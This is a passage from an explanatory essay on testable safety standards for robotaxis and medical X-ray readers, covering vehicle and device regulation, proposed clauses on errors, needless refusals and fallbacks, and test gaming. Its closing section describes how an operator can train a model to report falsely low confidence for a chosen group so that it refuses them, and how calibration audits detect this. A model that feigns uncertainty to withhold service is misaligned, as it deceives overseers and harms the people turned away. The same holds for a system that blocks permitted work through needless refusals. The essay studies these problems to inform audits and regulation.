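Here *β* is the car's maximum braking, 6 metres per second squared, *ρ* is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A tester can stage this cut-in on a track and see whether the car passes.

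The same regulation requires the car to refuse at the edge of its ODD. The car must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, failing light and missing lane markings, anticipate when it will leave the ODD, and bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the edge. Checking for these conditions would not reveal an unfamiliar vehicle on a permitted road in sunshine. The regulation also requires the car to detect road works and police officers, among other things, and respond to them "appropriately", which is again a principle.

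A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though a maker may use another measure if it can show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the driverless mileage that Waymo had reported by June 2026. The Commission changed parts of the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

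China has gone further than the UN in making its rules compulsory. Its national standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new types of level 3 and level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the user of a level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. These requirements are procedural, but they address the people delayed by a stalled car, whom a test of driving skill would overlook.

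### Rules for medicine

ISO 14971, the main risk standard for medical devices, also prescribes a process in which the maker identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, and keeps collecting information after sale. The maker decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the standard ranks the ways of reducing it: safe design first, then protective measures in the device, then warnings to users. By this ranking, an X-ray reader that refuses a child's image is better than one labelled "adults only".

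The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers test on data independent of the training data, report results for subgroups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after release. The recommendations are not binding and set no maximum error rate for all devices. Makers and the agency discuss specific numbers for each product.

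Several articles of the EU AI Act come close to the two-part requirement, but they mostly state principles. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. It also requires the maker to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output or stop it safely. Article 9 does require tests against thresholds fixed in advance, but the maker chooses them.

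None of these obligations applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments delaying them were in force by the end of July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to the X-ray reader. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle law.

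The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the detailed standards did not exist. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that companies were meant to have those standards before the rules applied. The standards could still turn "appropriate" into a testable requirement.

| | Limits on use | Refusal or fallback | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800** | Maker specifies them | One possible way to reduce risk | Process |
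| **UL 4600** | Maker specifies them | Safety case must cover leaving the domain | Process |
| **UN rules** | Maker describes the ODD | Fallback requirements | Principle and process |
| **EU vehicle regulation** | Maker sets the ODD | Safe stop at the boundary | Process, with numbers for some scenarios |
| **Texas rules** | Licence for the operator | Emergency response plans | Process |
| **ISO 14971** | Intended use | A protective measure ranks above a warning | Process |
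| **FDA draft guidance** | Intended use | Part of the maker's risk controls | Recommended process |
| **EU AI Act** | Intended purpose | Human ability to override or stop | Principle and process |

### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that existing guidance for machine learning cannot meet the demands of safety-critical systems, which need new standards, regulations and testing methods. It also wants general AI standards to fit together with those of each industry. A joint working group formed in late 2023 was drafting one attempt, ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions.

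The committee points out that diagnostic programs are now common partly because they advise a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. Safety engineers, by contrast, usually expect makers to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention. A program that reports scans without a doctor should therefore meet the engineering standard of evidence.

For cars, the committee suggests something like a driving test, in which the car would demonstrate skills in different light and weather. Test tracks cannot cover every combination of conditions, so the committee also wants accurate simulations of both the car and its surroundings. A group of experts would regularly update and randomise the scenarios so that makers could not design for particular ones. After release, companies would report crashes and near misses to an independent body and would have to upgrade deployed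 systems to remove the causes.

These proposals would fill much of the gap, but they set no minimum level of performance. They also focus on dangerous mistakes, while the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco show that a standard needs to limit unnecessary refusals too.

### A standard that a product could fail

To be testable, the two-part requirement needs at least seven clauses. The table gives examples of these clauses for an X-ray reader that answers "clear" or "disease" and for a robotaxi. The limits are invented for illustration, and a real standard would need to derive them from the harm involved.

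| Clause | X-ray reader | Car |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | Adults, standing, frontal chest X-rays from three named machines | One mapped city, roads up to 45 mph, no snow |
| **Errors** | Misses at most 3% of ill patients and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy ones, among those it answers | At most 0.75 injury crashes per million miles |
| **False refusals** | At most 5% of images in the domain | At most one needless stop in a live lane per 10,000 miles |
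| **Unfamiliar inputs** | Refuses 99% of other body parts, children and unlisted machines; refuses or flags 80% of lung diseases absent from training | Responds safely to 99% of closed lanes, floods and officers directing traffic, and to 95% of unknown objects |
| **Fallback** | Radiologist reads urgent cases within an hour and others within a day | 95% of stops end outside live lanes; remote help arrives within 30 seconds in 99% of cases |
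| **Unequal refusal** | No patient group has more than twice the average false-refusal rate | No district has more than twice the average rate of needless stops |
| **Records** | Every refusal and a random 5% of answers | Every refusal and a random sample of ordinary driving |

The same software with the same settings has to satisfy every clause. Otherwise a maker could pass the test on knees with a strict threshold and the test on false refusals with a loose one.

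Testers must be able to draw random cases from the declared domain, as Nessler and colleagues demand. For the X-ray reader, they could choose hospitals at random, weighted by how many chest X-rays each takes, then collect every eligible image from randomly chosen days. For the car, they could choose random times and stretches of road, weighted by traffic.

The clause must also require makers to say how the system will keep out anything they exclude. A car can avoid a foreign city by not driving there, and a program can read a patient's age from the hospital record. But a company cannot exclude police officers from its domain, because its cars cannot predict where one will step into the road.

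The limit on errors should apply to the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval, not to the measured rate. For example, the retinopathy trial of IDx-DR had a sensitivity target of 85 percent and measured 87.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 81.8 to 91.2 percent. The program met the target as the trial defined it, though its true sensitivity could have been below 85 percent.

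Suppose testers collect images until the reader has answered for 1,000 ill patients. If 12 percent of patients are ill, this takes at least 8,300 images. The reader may miss at most 20 of the 1,000 if the test is to show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is no more than 3 percent. A reader with a true miss rate of 1.5 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time, but one with a rate of 2 percent would pass only 56 percent of the time. Makers would therefore have to aim for a miss rate well below 3 percent.

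The illustrative limit for the car is about half the human injury-crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found. A fleet would meet it with eight or fewer injury crashes in 20 million miles. A fleet as good as Waymo's in the same study would pass this test about 89 percent of the time. Four million miles without an injury crash would give the same assurance, but even that fleet would achieve this only a third of the time.

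A company cannot drive 20 million driverless miles until it is allowed to operate without a safety driver. The authority would therefore have to approve a small fleet based on simulations, track tests and driving with a safety driver, and let it grow as evidence accumulates. Deaths are too rare to assess this way, so the safety case has to cover them with other evidence.

Neither limit should allow the system to do more harm than the service it replaces. If local radiologists miss 2 percent of ill patients under the same conditions, a limit of 3 percent is too high. A relative limit like the one in the Swedish breast screening trial would avoid this problem.

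Testers can count the X-ray reader's false refusals by comparing the answers it withheld with the labels. At the 5 percent limit, a hospital with 10,000 images a year would send up to 500 of them to radiologists unnecessarily. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a year.

A standard for autonomous cars needs a different count, because the cars' stops also hold up other people. Reviewers could watch recordings of stops in live lanes and judge whether a careful driver would have continued. They would disagree about some cases, so the standard should specify how many have to agree. It could also limit the total time a fleet blocks traffic, since one 25-minute stop can do more harm than ten 30-second stops.

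**Unfamiliar inputs.** This clause should name families of inputs and set a minimum rate of safe responses for each. With a single average, thousands of easily recognised knee images could hide a complete failure on new lung diseases. The minimum can be high for inputs that are unfamiliar because of the patient's age or the scanner, since the hospital can check those directly. It has to be lower for new diseases because detectors do badly on unfamiliar content from a familiar scanner. For these cases, "disease" should count as a safe answer because it sends the patient to a doctor.

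A test of an autonomous car should measure what the car does, since the Uber car in Tempe detected something and still did not act safely. Testers could close a lane with cones, signs and parked police cars in 300 random arrangements. If the car never enters the closed lane, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it would enter in fewer than 1 percent of such arrangements.

These minimums are not estimates of how the system will handle every unfamiliar input. The National Academies committee explains that novelty detection works only if the training data vary in all the important ways that new inputs will. Nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

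The safety of a refusal depends on what happens next, so the maker also needs evidence about the fallback. In a hospital, testers should measure how quickly radiologists read the refused images and how often they misread them. Refused images are probably harder than average, so radiologists' usual accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these.

The EU vehicle regulation shows why a required fallback also needs a test. It requires the car to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident, which is roughly what the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A useful test would put a dummy under the car and check that the car stays still.

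The regulation deals better with the danger of a car restarting too soon. A car that has reached a minimal risk condition may leave it only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. If a rule like this also covered ordinary stops, it would apply to the Waymo cars that passed school buses too soon. The regulation also requires test scenarios for failures of any remote services the car depends on.

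Tests should include a sudden increase in demand, because the power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed assistants who could handle an ordinary day. A standard could require the company to show that 99 percent of requests still get an answer within 30 seconds when ten times as many arrive. If the company cannot hire enough people for that, it can design the cars to make fewer requests or to wait at the kerb. A hospital needs a similar test, since one new scanner could raise refusals from 1 percent of its images to 31 percent within a day.

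The limits on errors should hold for each important group as well as on average. Finding 1,000 ill people in a group that makes up 5 percent of patients would take about 167,000 randomly sampled images, so testers should deliberately collect more images from such groups.

Equal refusal rates are a less suitable goal, because the program should refuse more images from some groups, such as patients with cataracts. The illustrative limit therefore applies only to false refusals. The standard should also require a comparison of how long each group waits for the fallback. For cars, it should require the same comparisons between districts, and a check that crash rates are no higher for groups such as wheelchair users.

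The EU regulation already requires cars to record requests to a remote operator, minimal risk manoeuvres, emergency braking or steering, and detected collisions. Each entry includes the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The standard could also require a record of what the car would have done if it had not refused, because reviewers need this to identify false refusals. The X-ray reader should store its withheld answer and the radiologist's finding for the same purpose.

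Missed refusals are harder to record because the system flags nothing when they happen. Reviewers have to find them in random samples, complaints, crash reports and later diagnoses. A single hospital may find too few to learn from. In the earlier example, re-reading one in twenty automatic reports revealed one mistake every two years. But 100 such hospitals together would re-read about 12,300 scans a year and find about 55 mistakes, enough to notice soon if the rate doubled.

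### Inputs that nobody can list

Any list of unfamiliar inputs will be incomplete, since it cannot include diseases that have not yet appeared. Passing tests based on such a list could give false assurance about the cases where refusal matters most.

Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some families secret. If they draw 30 families at random from a large collection and a system handles all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than 10 percent of the families in that collection. This is evidence of some general ability, but it depends on how the testers built the collection, because the diseases a system meets in practice are not drawn from it.

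A safety case has to cover what the tests leave out. It might explain that a radiologist sees every urgent patient regardless of the program's output, so an undetected new disease causes a delay of at most one day. Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to include evidence that the system will stay safe throughout its life, and the system to log events that would invalidate the case. If a carmaker had assumed that its cars would never enter a closed lane, it would then have to revise the safety case after the first car did.

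Monitoring can also give a rough estimate of how much remains unknown. Suppose reviewers look at *n* inputs and sort the odd ones into kinds, and *N*₁ of the kinds occur exactly once. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next input is of a kind nobody has seen as

$$\Pr[\text{new kind}] \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If a group of hospitals reviews 200,000 images and finds 30 kinds of oddity that each occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next image shows a new kind is about 1 in 6,700. A hospital with 10,000 images a year should expect one or two new kinds a year. An authority could require this number to fall below some limit before radiologists stop checking the program's answers.

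The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the oddities into kinds. It also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same process, so it would not have predicted COVID-19. But a standard could use it to require more caution where surprises are still frequent.

### Training to the test

Developers can tune a system to any test set they can obtain, so a standard based on a fixed collection of X-rays would soon measure how well systems have been tuned to that collection.

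Random sampling from the declared domain helps here because testers can draw new images for every test. The National Academies' proposal to randomise and update driving scenarios serves the same purpose. New tests are expensive because experts have to label thousands of images each time, so an independent laboratory would probably have to run them and charge the makers.

Even when each test uses fresh data, a maker can keep trying. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing one test. If the chance is 5 percent each time, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. The testing body should therefore register every attempt and make each one stricter than the last. It could allow a 2.5 percent chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 1.25 percent on the second, and half as much each time after that, which would keep the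 total chance of a lucky pass from exceeding 5 percent, however many attempts the maker makes.

Secret families of unfamiliar inputs also become less useful as tests, because makers learn from each failure. If a car fails on a fallen tree, its maker will add fallen trees to the training data. This makes the car safer, but testers then need another family of inputs to test how it responds to something new.

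### Different numbers for different systems

Requiring the same error rate of all learned systems would be far too strict for some and too lax for others. A mistake by an acne program usually means a few weeks of using an ineffective cream, while a mistake by a car at 70 miles an hour can kill several people. The units also differ, so nobody can compare errors per image with crashes per mile.

The clauses can stay the same across industries while each one sets its own numbers. Even within medicine, the right threshold for refusal depends on the fallback. The earlier rule says to refuse when (*p* − *q*)*C* > *h*, which is the same as

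$$p > q + \frac{h}{C}$$

Given the figures in the earlier example, the program should refuse when its chance of error is above 15 percent in the hospital, but only when it is above 60 percent in the remote clinic, where patients wait weeks for a radiologist. Using the hospital's threshold in the clinic would worsen outcomes there.

Approval should therefore cover a product together with its fallback. Google's retinopathy program would then have needed different evidence for a Thai clinic with no dark room, far from the nearest specialist, than for a hospital where staff could retake a photograph. This would be more work for regulators than approving the software once, but it would address a cause of harm that current texts mostly leave to the maker's risk assessment.

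### Shrinking the domain

A maker whose system fails can declare a smaller domain and try again. Suppose 5 percent of ill patients have an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, and the X-ray reader misses the illness in 40 percent of them but in only 2 percent of the others. Its overall miss rate is 3.9 percent, above the limit of 3 percent. If the maker excludes patients with implants from the domain, the rate falls to 2 percent.

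Excluding inputs from a system's domain is cheating only if nothing keeps those inputs out. If the software reliably recognises implants and sends those patients to a radiologist, the smaller domain protects them. California did something similar when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. The rule that makers may exclude only what they can keep out would allow both exclusions. The tests on unfamiliar inputs should include whatever the maker has excluded.

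A maker could still shrink the domain until its product is safe but nearly useless. The standard should therefore require makers to publish the share of all cases that their system answers, counting both excluded and refused cases as unanswered, so that buyers can compare that share with the price. If the domain covers 70 percent of a hospital's chest X-rays and the system refuses 5 percent of those, it answers about two thirds of the total.

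Driving standards also need to set a minimum domain, because other road users do not choose which robotaxis they meet. This minimum could include everything that ordinarily happens on a permitted road, such as ambulances, road works and failed traffic lights. The car would have to respond safely to all of these, though it could have help driving through them. A company whose cars could not meet the minimum on a particular kind of road would have to keep them off it.

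### Refusal as a pretext

A company can also use refusal to turn away people it does not want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to report low confidence for chosen inputs while its answers to them stay accurate. The operator adds a term to the training loss that lowers confidence for the targeted group and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

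Suppose a chain of clinics wants fewer patients from a group that is expensive to treat. Its program would diagnose 97 percent of them correctly, but the chain trains it to report only 60 percent confidence. Because the program refuses any case below 90 percent confidence, all these patients go onto a waiting list for a specialist, and the chain can tell them it is only being careful.

Calibration can reveal the manipulation, because the program reports 60 percent confidence in these answers but is right 97 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor look for such gaps on a reference set of cases with known answers. The company could try to show the auditor an unmanipulated model and use another on patients. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove that the scores came from the model it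 actually uses without revealing the model.

The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group and the auditor checks more than the average calibration error. If the group makes up 2 percent of the cases, a gap of 37 percentage points adds only 0.74 points to that average. The gap is obvious, however, when the auditor examines the cases with 60 percent confidence separately.

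A company can also deny service without changing the confidence scores. It can set a higher threshold for some patients, exclude them from the declared domain, or give them a slow fallback. The clause on unequal refusal would catch many of these methods because it is based on a comparison of what happens to people, whatever the cause. For example, if a robotaxi company says the roads in a poor district are too uncertain for its cars, an auditor can replay the recorded trips and check how often the cars would have driven safely.
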